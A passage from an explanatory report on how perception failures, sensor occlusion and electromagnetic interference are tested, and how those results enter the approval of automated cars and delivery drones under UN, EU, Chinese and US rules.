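Missing information was thus more dangerous than false information. But the rates do not show how often an error leads to a collision, because the errors were not always active. The team set the probability of an error to 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent. In half of the settings, the simulator randomly determined at the start of each run whether the error would be present throughout. On average, the error was present in about 18 percent of those runs. The overall odds ratio for those runs was 3.86, which corresponds to a collision rate of about 4.8 percent. If the runs without an active error had the baseline rate, the car must have crashed in about 20 percent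 of the runs with one.

The details of the situation mattered as much as the type of error. A 25-degree rotation to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 s made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 s tripled the odds. Perception errors that hid the third vehicle in the stream, or added a phantom in its place, reduced collisions. The ranking could therefore change at another junction or with a more sophisticated planner, as Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge.

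The smallest distance to another vehicle shrank by an average of 1.62 m when the error probability was 1 percent, almost as much as the 1.77 m at 50 percent. Such rare errors can hardly have so large an effect, so something else may have differed between the runs with and without injection. Comparing only the runs with injection avoids this problem. Among these, the collision rate rose from about 0.8 percent at the lowest error probability to about 10 percent at the highest.

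Tests with random errors can also miss rare but dangerous combinations. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) first adjusted a simulated driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples from an error model in each scenario. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the collision rate is below 3 percent. They then searched for harmful error sequences and found some in all five scenarios. In one left turn, the car crashed although the simulated perception missed a vehicle only once in 384 chances and its average position error was 12 cm. Small random changes to such sequences often prevented the collision, which suggests that each sequence is rare, but nobody can calculate their combined probability.

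### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for systems that can be unsafe even when they work as built, sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car reliably stops for a pedestrian in clear view | The developers know that the lidar cannot see the road in heavy spray |
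| Unknown | Nobody has tested a cyclist towing a canoe, but the car would cope | Low sun and a reflective lorry together hide a cyclist, and nobody has noticed |

Developers reduce the known unsafe area by improving the system or by excluding conditions from its operational design domain. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving on ordinary roads. When they find one, they can fix the problem and add the scenario to their tests. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to find every dangerous scenario.

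### Can a list of scenarios be complete?

Supporters of scenario-based testing argue that a list of scenarios can cover an operational design domain well enough if testers group similar situations and test each group. Ten factors, such as rain, light and traffic density, with five levels each have almost 10 million combinations. But a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels at least once, and many faults need only one or two factors to appear. A list also ensures that testers check rare but obvious dangers, which random driving may miss.

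Critics object that engineers choose the factors and groups, so the list reflects what they already suspect. Gottschalk and Rottmann note that fatal accidents involving automated driving functions have started in situations that people would have considered harmless. They therefore include apparently uneventful images in their estimate of the data needed, although they accept that someone may find a reliable way to separate harmless scenes from dangerous ones. In the search by Sadeghi and colleagues, failing cases lay close to harmless ones, so one successful test does not show that the rest of the group is safe.

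A risk estimate requires evidence that the scenarios missing from the list together add little risk. It does not require proof that the list is complete, which the critics rightly say nobody can give. Random driving can provide some of this evidence. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is roughly the share of recorded encounters whose type has occurred exactly once. If 40 of 10,000 recorded encounters are the only ones of their type, that probability is about 0.4 percent. The estimate depends on how finely the testers define the types, and it does not measure how dangerous the new types will be. For rare and deadly scenarios, the developer again needs the very long test distances implied by the 3/n bound.

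The list also has to change over time. Pissoort and Armstrong expected new mobile networks, wireless chargers and faster power electronics to alter the electromagnetic environment within a few years. New vehicle shapes and road layouts can also change how objects in a scene are occluded. A list that was adequate when a car went on sale can therefore become outdated even if the car hasn't changed.

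## How test results enter the approval of automated vehicles

Proving statistically that an automated car is safe would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and regulators have to decide whether to allow its sale long before it has driven that far. They therefore rely on tests, documents and later reports from the road. How much of this evidence an authority checks in advance depends on the country.

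### Checks before sale and checks afterwards

Under type approval, which the EU, Japan and China use, a manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles to an authority or its appointed test laboratory. If the authority approves the type, the manufacturer can sell every vehicle that matches it.

The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The agency tests some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order a recall even if a vehicle meets every standard. If no standard covers a weakness, such as poor detection in spray, the manufacturer doesn't have to test for it, and the weakness may become known only through crashes.

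The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, to suit both countries that use type approval and those that use self-certification. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has the same technical requirements, but each country has to write it into its own law, with either type approval or self-certification, as the software company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. The US and China helped to draft the GTR, but it does not bind manufacturers there until their governments write it into law.

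Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

### What the UN rules ask for

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to disposal. It also needs a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. After sale, it must monitor its vehicles and report on their safety. The authority assesses this material and can run its own confirmatory tests.

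Both sets of rules rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A result such as "the car missed 3 of 200 hidden pedestrians" therefore has no fixed consequence. The manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the authority decides whether it agrees.

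Under the draft global regulation, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than matching average traffic, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. But the draft guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it determines this level and does not presume that any approach is better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. If one manufacturer compared its car with a model of human reaction times and another used crash statistics, their results would be hard to compare.

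Whether the tests cover enough situations is also partly a matter of judgement. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes assessing coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but acknowledges that none of these is sufficient alone. For example, a manufacturer could test a vehicle on every type of road without ever testing how it responds to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van in the rain.

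An annex to No. 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals relevant to an ADS, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The rules do not define a standard test with a set reaction window for these behaviours, so the manufacturer chooses how long a hidden person stays hidden. The tests with hidden road users showed that this choice can decide the result.

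Some requirements in No. 185 may have no specific assessment, and some assessments may have no matching requirement, according to a paper the UK submitted in September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The guidance is unlikely to settle such questions before the start date, because the forum expects to vote on it only in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and it will not be binding.

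The UK and its approval authority have also considered approving an ADS as a separate unit that a supplier could sell to several carmakers. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every model. It would also risk missing interference failures, since the sensor in the Stellantis study failed at different frequencies on a test bench than in a car. The UK paper suggests keeping some validation in the vehicle.

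### Sensor failures and the limits of the ODD

When a sensor fails or the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the automated driving system (ADS) may have to stop the car. The UN rules call the result a mitigated risk condition. Some systems first ask a user to take over, while others have to manage without one. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, proposes that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the ODD.

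The draft guidance describes a car that has stopped completely with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The rules do not prescribe how the car reaches this state. The right place to stop depends on the fault. A car that has lost one side camera can probably reach the hard shoulder, but one that has lost its whole forward view may have to stop in its lane.

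This flexibility creates a gap in reporting. Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text does not require a report if the car stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stops in the fast lane because of mud on a sensor could therefore count as a successful fallback.

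Reports from the road can also miss silent failures. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested possible warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the road user ahead scored 0.883, meaning it ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88 percent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But an automated car would normally calculate both measures from its own sensor data. If a pedestrian is missing from the object list, the car records no distance to that pedestrian, and the data may not show a near miss.

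### The EU prescribes tests for automated parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for automated vehicles that operate in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It combines tests and scenario parameters with the manufacturer's evidence. Its definition of critical scenarios includes heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras, and its definition of operational safety covers missed and false detections.

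Under its benchmark, which differs from the UN one, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. For a shuttle bus, the comparison would be with professionally driven buses, which may be a demanding standard.

Until 2026 manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. In return, the Commission added a list of test scenarios, from which the manufacturer selects those relevant to its ODD. Several concern perception directly:

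| Test | What testers do | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | Send an object across the car's path, both in view and from behind an obstruction | Avoid a collision |
| Sensor occlusion | Cover the sensors that watch the path ahead | React safely |
| Special objects | Place objects that are hard to detect, such as low-contrast ones, at random in the path | Compensate for the sensors' limits |
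| Sensor failure | Cut the data connection of a sensor while the car is driving | Detect the failure and react appropriately |
| Loss of radio link | Interrupt the wireless signal from the car park | Manage the failure safely |

The approval authority sets the pass criteria, so two countries could apply different ones. The scenario list doesn't specify the distance at which the hidden object appears or how many times to repeat a test, and a single successful run would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. A completely covered sensor is also easy to detect, so a thin film of dirt that only reduces the detection range would be a harder test.

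The hidden-object test lets the car choose its own speed, unlike the track tests of emergency braking, and requires it to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. If a person appears 4 m ahead, a car with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 18 km/h or less, so it has to slow down near obstructions to pass the test.

Cutting the wireless signal tests how the vehicle responds to a lost connection. It does not test for electromagnetic interference, such as whether a radio field could corrupt the data from a camera. The EU covers immunity to radio fields under UN Regulation No. 10, which is part of whole-vehicle approval.

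### China adds independent tests

China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 systems, which may need a user to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not depend on a user. It does not cover automated parking. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

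China's standard builds on the GTR but requires more independent checks of the evidence. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes three layers of assessment. The authorities review the company's ability to manage safety, audit its safety file, and have a third party run simulation, track and road tests. The standard has requirements for particular scenarios and test scenarios adapted to Chinese traffic. Companion standards supply the test methods, so they will largely determine how demanding any test with hidden road users is.

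It is also more specific about where the vehicle may stop. If a Level 3 user fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This narrows the gap in the UN reporting rules, because a stop in the fast lane would have to be justified.

According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a draft road traffic law would also require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules, and a draft standard for such a test went out for consultation in September 2026. The guide was compiled with the help of language models, so its details need checking against the official texts.

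### The United States has few requirements of its own

No federal standard specifies how well an ADS must perceive its surroundings. The closest is the hidden-child test in FMVSS 127, which covers only automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly automated ones. A review like this can remove obstacles, such as rules that assume a driver's seat, without adding any test of perception.

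NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated vehicles. The proposed topics include safety cases and test methods, and comments are open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January 2026, the agency also asked for views on the draft GTR, including how it might relate to future US rules (NHTSA, 2026). Although the guidance is voluntary, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes. NHTSA sought to renew this requirement in 2026 with fewer reporting duties.

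U.S. states control whether automated vehicles can use their roads. California requires a permit for driverless deployment, and manufacturers must describe the vehicle's operational design domain in their application. Texas asks companies to declare that a vehicle can come to a safe stop if its automated driving system fails. Neither state requires vehicles to pass a standard occlusion or electromagnetic interference test to get permission.

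The table compares the positions.

| Rules | Tests with hidden road users or covered sensors | EMI tests |
|---|---|---|
| UN No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Largely left to the manufacturer, with confirmatory tests by the authority | Separate, in UN Regulation No. 10 for type approval |
| EU, valet parking | Prescribed, but the authority sets the pass criteria | Separate, in UN Regulation No. 10 |
| EU, other uses | Some scenarios set by the regulation, others chosen by the manufacturer | Separate, in UN Regulation No. 10 |
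| China | Scenario tests by a third party, with methods in companion standards | Separate, in the national standard GB 34660 |
| US, federal | Absent for ADS; hidden-child test for emergency braking adopted but not yet mandatory | Absent |
| California and Texas | Left to the manufacturer | Absent |

None of the automated driving rules covers occlusion and electromagnetic interference together, so no authority has to check whether a car still detects a half-hidden pedestrian near a transmitter.

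### How one bad result changes a car's approval

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a motorway system that drives at up to 110 km/h. On a wet track, testers drive a car fitted with the system next to a rig that throws up as much spray as a lorry, and measure how far away the system detects a stationary car ahead. The detection distances are invented. The stopping distances are calculated for a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s².

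| Speed | Detection distance in heavy spray | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 95 m | 36 m | 59 m |
| 80 km/h | 75 m | 61 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 91 m | −36 m |

At 100 km/h the car would hit the obstacle. At 80 km/h it would stop 14 m short, but an extra delay of only about 0.6 s would use up that margin.

The manufacturer could narrow the ODD to speeds of up to 70 km/h in heavy spray. The EU regulation explicitly allows this, since its definition of a "control strategy" includes a temporary reduction in maximum speed. This is better than excluding heavy spray from the ODD altogether, because the system would then have to hand over or stop whenever a lorry threw up enough water, and a stationary car on a motorway in poor visibility is a hazard.

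The car has to detect spray to apply a speed limit for it, so the manufacturer adds a monitor that checks for false lidar echoes close to the car and for objects that the radar detects but the lidar does not. If the monitor needs 2 s and the car then slows from 110 to 70 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s², the car spends 7.6 s and 200 m above its new limit. For part of that distance, it could not stop in time for an obstacle it detected late, so the system also has to slow the car on wet roads before it overtakes a lorry. If the spray becomes too dense even for 70 km/h, or the monitor fails, the fallback takes the car to the nearest safe stopping place.

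The testers then repeat the failed runs and add new ones, because the engineers have tuned the monitor on the old ones. They also test on dry roads, where a false alarm would make the car slow to 70 km/h in front of faster traffic. If the engineers also retrain the detector, they create a new version of the system that needs to be validated again, according to an industry document on AI summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

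In the old safety case, the manufacturer claimed that the car detects stationary vehicles in time in all permitted weather. It has to replace that claim with several narrower ones.

| Revised claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At 70 km/h in heavy spray, the car stops for a stationary vehicle | Repeated track runs at and slightly above 70 km/h |
| The monitor misses fewer than 1% of spray episodes | 300 independent episodes without a miss |
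| The car is already slow enough when it enters the spray of a lorry | Track runs and simulation of overtaking |
| The fallback ends in a safe place | Test stops and simulation of the motorways in the ODD |
| The tests match real traffic | Reports of how long cars drive above 70 km/h in spray |

Under No. 185, the authority would assess the revised argument and could repeat the run at 70 km/h. In China, a third party would test the car as well. In the US, the manufacturer could take the same steps but would not have to show the result to any federal authority before the car went on sale.

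Narrowing the ODD is much less effective for electromagnetic interference. If a car's camera fails in a strong field at 240 MHz, the manufacturer could exclude such fields from the ODD, but cars do not normally measure field strength. A map could mark fixed transmitters but not a radio in a passing van. An earlier Chinese draft guideline on market access, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, nevertheless included the electromagnetic environment in the ODD, along with weather and light, and required the car to detect whether it was still within its operating conditions. For most interference faults, the realistic remedy is better shielding or a check on the camera data, followed by a new immunity test.

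### Fixed tests or the manufacturer's own argument

Supporters of fixed tests want every car to face the same task with the same pass mark. A laboratory can repeat such a test, buyers can compare the results, and a car that hits the dummy fails whatever its manufacturer argues. A safety case is written by the company that wants to sell the car, and its engineers choose the scenarios, the human benchmark and the acceptable risk. An authority with a small staff then has to find any flaws in thousands of pages. If it lacks the expertise, it can end up checking only that the documents exist.

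The argument for having manufacturers make their own safety case is that a fixed test shows little. Even a long series of passes covers only one situation, and developers who know it in advance can tune the software to it. Vehicles also differ too much for one list of tests. A car park shuttle does not need a test at 100 km/h, and a car without lidar has different weaknesses from one with eight lidars. In the spray example, the car would have passed a standard rain test at 80 km/h, but the result would have revealed nothing about 100 km/h. A safety case forces the manufacturer to look for the speed at which its system fails. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as the central difference between the draft GTR and a single performance metric.

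UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is meant to improve the quality of safety cases. It lists hazards and topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, and it requires developers to justify any omissions and obtain an independent assessment. It sets no minimum performance levels, so an authority may still need to reject a car that has a thorough safety case under UL 4600.

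Track tests and safety cases both work less well for software that uses a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. In a paper for the UN working group, Japan raised concerns that such systems offer limited insight into how they decide and that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce. Without a separate list of detected objects, testers cannot easily tell whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and reacted badly, which weakens the argument in the safety case. A fixed track test still shows the outcome clearly, but only for the runs on that day.

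The stronger position is to require both fixed tests and a safety case. The fixed tests would be a minimum, covering hazards that nearly every road vehicle meets, such as a child behind a parked car, a dirty sensor or a radio field that corrupts images without a warning. Authorities could vary the distances and timing at random, which would make it harder to tune a vehicle to the tests, and publish the limits to keep the tests fair. The safety case would cover what is specific to the vehicle, such as its speed limit in spray. The EU's parking rules and the Chinese standard already do some of this. The UN rules could follow, since seven parties, including the US, China and the EU, proposed in November 2026 to start work on amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

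## How test results enter the approval of drones

Aviation authorities assess the planned flight as well as the drone, because a drone that is harmless over a field can be dangerous over a market square. In the EU, a light drone that stays below 120 m and in its pilot's sight usually falls into the "open" category, which requires no authorisation. Drones that carry people belong to the "certified" category, with rules similar to those for crewed aircraft. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall between the two, in the "specific" category, where the operator has to show that the risk is acceptable.

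The usual way to show this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million hours where pilots avoid each other mostly by sight, and fewer than one per billion hours where air traffic control separates aircraft.

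### A parcel flight over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a drone 1.8 m across that can reach 28 m/s. It will fly below 100 m, beyond the pilot's sight, over a suburb with up to 3,000 people per square kilometre.

The operator describes the flight, then looks up the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the most densely populated part of the route. A drone of up to 3 m with a top speed of up to 35 m/s is in class 6 if that part of the route has fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below.

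Safety measures can lower the class. The class drops by one point because most people in the suburb are indoors and the drone would not break through a roof. A parachute backed by adequate evidence lowers it by another point, to a final class of 4.

The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d. Low flights over towns outside controlled airspace normally start in class c. The operator can lower the class to b by showing that its route and flying hours avoid most of the local traffic.

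The two classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The table shows how changes to the flight affect it.

| Version of the flight | Ground risk | Air risk | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland with under 50 people per km², parachute | 3 | b | II |
| Suburb, parachute | 4 | b | III |
| Suburb, parachute, more air traffic | 4 | c | IV |
| Suburb, no parachute | 5 | b | IV |
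| Suburb, no parachute and no credit for roofs | 6 | b | V |

### What each level demands

The SAIL limits how often the operation may get out of control. EASA defines loss of control broadly, to include any situation "whose outcome highly relies on providence".

| SAIL | Highest rate of loss of control | Failure-free flight hours accepted as evidence | Who confirms the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|
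| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | The designer |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | The designer |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | The designer |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | Not considered feasible | EASA, in a design verification report |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | Not considered feasible | EASA, with a type certificate |
| VI | 1 in 1 million hours | Not considered feasible | EASA, with a type certificate |

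The flight hours follow from the 3/n bound. By the same calculation, SAIL IV would require 30,000 hours without a loss of control, which would take 20 drones flying eight hours a day about six months. Any design change during that time could undermine the evidence already collected.

At SAIL III, the parcel drone may lose control up to once in 1,000 hours. Meeting the target of one death per million hours requires that fewer than one in 1,000 of these events kill someone. The safety argument therefore depends as much on the parachute and the roofs as on the drone's reliability.

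Ordinary operations can also count as evidence. An operator with a SAIL II authorisation for areas of up to 500 people per square kilometre could fly 3,000 hours without losing control and then apply to fly over areas ten times as dense. The hours must cover the full range of conditions in which the operator intends to fly, including the limits. Flight hours in which the drone was never exposed to a strong radio field are not evidence that it can withstand one.

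SORA also lists 17 operational safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. The SAIL determines how well the operator must meet each objective and how strong the proof must be. Even good equipment gets only a low rating if the proof that it meets an objective is weak.

### Where navigation, link and sensor failures enter

The table compares the requirements for the parcel drone at SAIL III and IV.

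| Problem | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or lost satellite navigation | The operator has evidence that the service is adequate and monitors it | The operator also demonstrates this, and the authority checks the evidence |
| Weak or lost radio link | The designer declares the link's performance, and an unlicensed frequency may be enough | EASA verifies the design, and some operations need a licensed frequency |
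| Harsh surroundings | The designer has evidence that the drone copes with the conditions in its manual | The design follows recognised environmental standards |
| Wires, branches and buildings | No separate objective | No separate objective |

The glossary lists EMI as one of the surrounding conditions, and the guidance gives DO-160, the aircraft equipment standard described earlier, as an example of a suitable standard. But the guidance sets no field strength that every drone must withstand. A designer could therefore meet the SAIL III objective with a manual that allows flight only in weak fields, even though the operator cannot easily measure the fields along a route.

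SORA has no objective for wires and buildings because its purpose is to protect people rather than drones. Hitting a wire counts as a loss of control and so adds to the overall loss-of-control rate, but SORA doesn't require anyone to measure how far away the drone detects the wire.

Operators also need procedures for when a drone loses satellite navigation, and they have to explain how they would detect the loss. These procedures work when jamming leaves the receiver without a position. In the simulated spoofing attack described earlier, the drone drifted by up to 5.6 m without an alarm, so nothing would have triggered them.

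Another set of requirements, called containment, keeps the drone out of neighbouring areas. The operator considers the area within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or within 5 km if that is farther. For the parcel drone, the distance is 5.04 km. Low containment is enough at SAIL III if the average population density in this area is below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km of the flight area.

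If a stadium next to the route fills with 60,000 spectators, the drone needs medium containment. This means that no single failure of the drone, or of an outside system such as satellite navigation, may take it beyond its safety buffer. An independent system that ends the flight can meet this requirement, but it would be much less independent if it relied on the same satellite signals to locate the drone.

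For containment, the designer must explicitly consider electromagnetic interference, but a short written explanation with diagrams can be enough. Deliberately causing failures in flight would be more convincing. EASA says such tests may help show that a drone stays under control, but the authorities are still working out how to credit them, so operators have to propose them case by case.

### How good does detect-and-avoid have to be?

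A pilot who can see the drone can also look out for other aircraft, and SORA accepts this in every air risk class. Observers along the route can do the same if they can warn the pilot within 15 seconds. The guidance assumes observers can see aircraft up to about 3.7 km away. An aeroplane at 60 m/s covers that distance in about a minute, so a 15-second delay takes up a quarter of that time.

When the drone flies beyond its pilot's sight, it needs a technical system or another way of avoiding traffic. The 2019 edition of SORA set the highest acceptable risk ratio at 0.66 for air risk class b, 0.33 for c and 0.1 for d. The parcel drone, in class b, could therefore pass with a system that left about two-thirds of the collision risk. This low requirement makes sense only if the estimate of local air traffic is right, because most of the safety comes from the traffic being sparse.

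At the strictest level, whether a system passes can depend on the choice of test conditions. The camera in the earlier example had a best possible risk ratio of 0.05 without glare from the low sun and 0.115 with it, so it could meet a limit of 0.1 only in tests that left out the glare.

### Vision software that learns from examples

Under medium and high containment, software that could send the drone out of its buffer has to follow a recognised development standard. Under conventional standards, engineers trace each part of the program back to a written requirement. But a neural network that detects aircraft has millions of learned numbers, none of which individually corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a helicopter at 1 km".

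EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning offers an alternative called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their images represent those conditions, and keep the test images separate from the training images. They then check that the network performs as well on the drone's computer as it did during development. The guidance covers networks that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this work into formal specifications.

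For a camera that looks for other aircraft, the developer would need images with haze, low sun and cluttered backgrounds, and would have to report performance in each condition. Separate reporting addresses the weakness of average scores discussed earlier. However, the concept paper does not set a general limit on missed aircraft. It covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so it does not cover a drone that avoids traffic with nobody able to step in.

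### American type certificates and waivers

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that operators need an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond their sight. Waivers let the FAA consider the details of each flight, but they work poorly in disasters, when a search or inspection may stretch over dozens of miles.

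The FAA has also certified delivery drones through durability and reliability testing. Matternet's M2 became the first to receive a type certificate this way, in September 2022. Under the FAA's criteria for the M2, the manufacturer must fly the drone repeatedly on realistic routes and up to its limits of weight, wind and temperature. No flight may end in a crash, a loss of control, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area.

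These criteria address interference more directly than SORA does. The test conditions have to match the expected operation, including its EMI and strong radio fields. The manufacturer also has to show in tests that a probable failure of the GPS or the control link doesn't make the drone lose control or leave its area. Detecting aircraft and obstacles is optional, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate it only if it wants approval for that function.

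As with the flight hours under SORA, a clean record covers only the radio fields that the drone happened to meet.

### Part 108 and the dispute over right of way

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), according to the software company AirData. They would operate from access-controlled sites and fly no higher than 400 feet (122 m), according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, the manufacturer would declare that the drone meets standards accepted by the FAA. Those standards would largely determine which interference tests the drone has to pass.

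The Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline set by Congress, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The government had already missed a 1 February deadline set by a presidential order. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final text since 10 July. The text was not public when the FAA submitted it, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, so the final requirements may differ from the proposal.

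DroneXL (2026) calls the change to right of way the most contested part. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, flying in busy controlled airspace or flying over the most densely populated areas.

Supporters point out that a drone can avoid an aircraft much more reliably if it receives the aircraft's position by radio than if it has to find the aircraft with a camera. Pilots' organisations object that a pilot cannot give way to a drone too small to see. The FAA usually estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to notice and avoid another aircraft. At 60 m/s, the pilot would have to see the drone from 750 m away, where a drone 1 m across looks about a seventh as wide as the full moon.

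The pilots' argument is stronger when aircraft carry no broadcast equipment. A rule requiring a pilot to give way does not make the drone visible, so the drone still needs a sensor that can detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Relying on broadcasts also leaves both the drone and the crewed aircraft vulnerable to jamming of satellite navigation.

The FAA responded in January 2026 by asking for more comments on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Drone industry officials cited in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard the rule as only a starting point for flying on a commercial scale.

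### China's mandatory standard

China sets product requirements that do not depend on a risk assessment for each route. Its first mandatory standard for civil drones, GB 42590-2023, took effect on 1 June 2024 and applies to micro, light and small drones other than model aircraft. According to the testing company 中认联科 (2024), the standard's 17 areas include electromagnetic compatibility, protection of the data link, and sensing and avoiding obstacles. A buyer therefore gets some assurance even for a drone flown only within sight of its pilot, for which European operators need no SORA assessment.

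The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Electromagnetic compatibility requirements and test methods* (2020) is a separate recommended standard for small and light drones. It describes tests for the radio energy a drone emits and for its immunity to radio fields, electrostatic discharge and magnetic fields at mains frequency. The magnetic test is particularly relevant to flights near power lines.

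ACCEM's draft trade standard *Safety inspection and test procedures for electromagnetic environmental interference*, which went out for comment in 2025, would add tests of complete low-altitude aircraft, both civil and military. The company that proposed the draft is a test laboratory, so it has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in more testing.

### Who tests, what counts as a pass, and is jamming covered?

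| Route | Who runs the tests | What counts as a pass | Deliberate jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORA, SAIL I–III | Designer and operator | Declarations with varying evidence, or enough failure-free hours | Outside the scope, but operators plan for loss of navigation |
| SORA, SAIL IV–VI | Designer and operator, with EASA verifying the design | EASA and the national authority accept the evidence | As above |
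| US durability and reliability | Manufacturer, under FAA oversight | No crash, loss of control or escape in the required flights | Tests cover loss of GPS and of the link, whatever the cause |
| US Part 108, as proposed | Manufacturer | Compliance with standards the FAA accepts | Depends on those standards |
| China | Manufacturers and test laboratories | Compliance with the requirements for the product | Ordinary immunity tests do not imitate jamming |

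SORA explicitly excludes security, although national authorities may consider it separately. One practical reason is that engineers can estimate how often a receiver breaks down, but not how often someone will switch on a jammer along a particular route. Still, a drone that cannot determine its position poses the same danger to people below whether the cause is a broken receiver or a jammer.

Jamming can also disable the radio link and satellite navigation at the same time, and separate tests of the two failures do not cover this case. An authority could require a combined test that needs no permission to transmit a jamming signal. The testers would disconnect the satellite antenna and the radio link while the drone flies over an empty, controlled area, and measure where it comes down.
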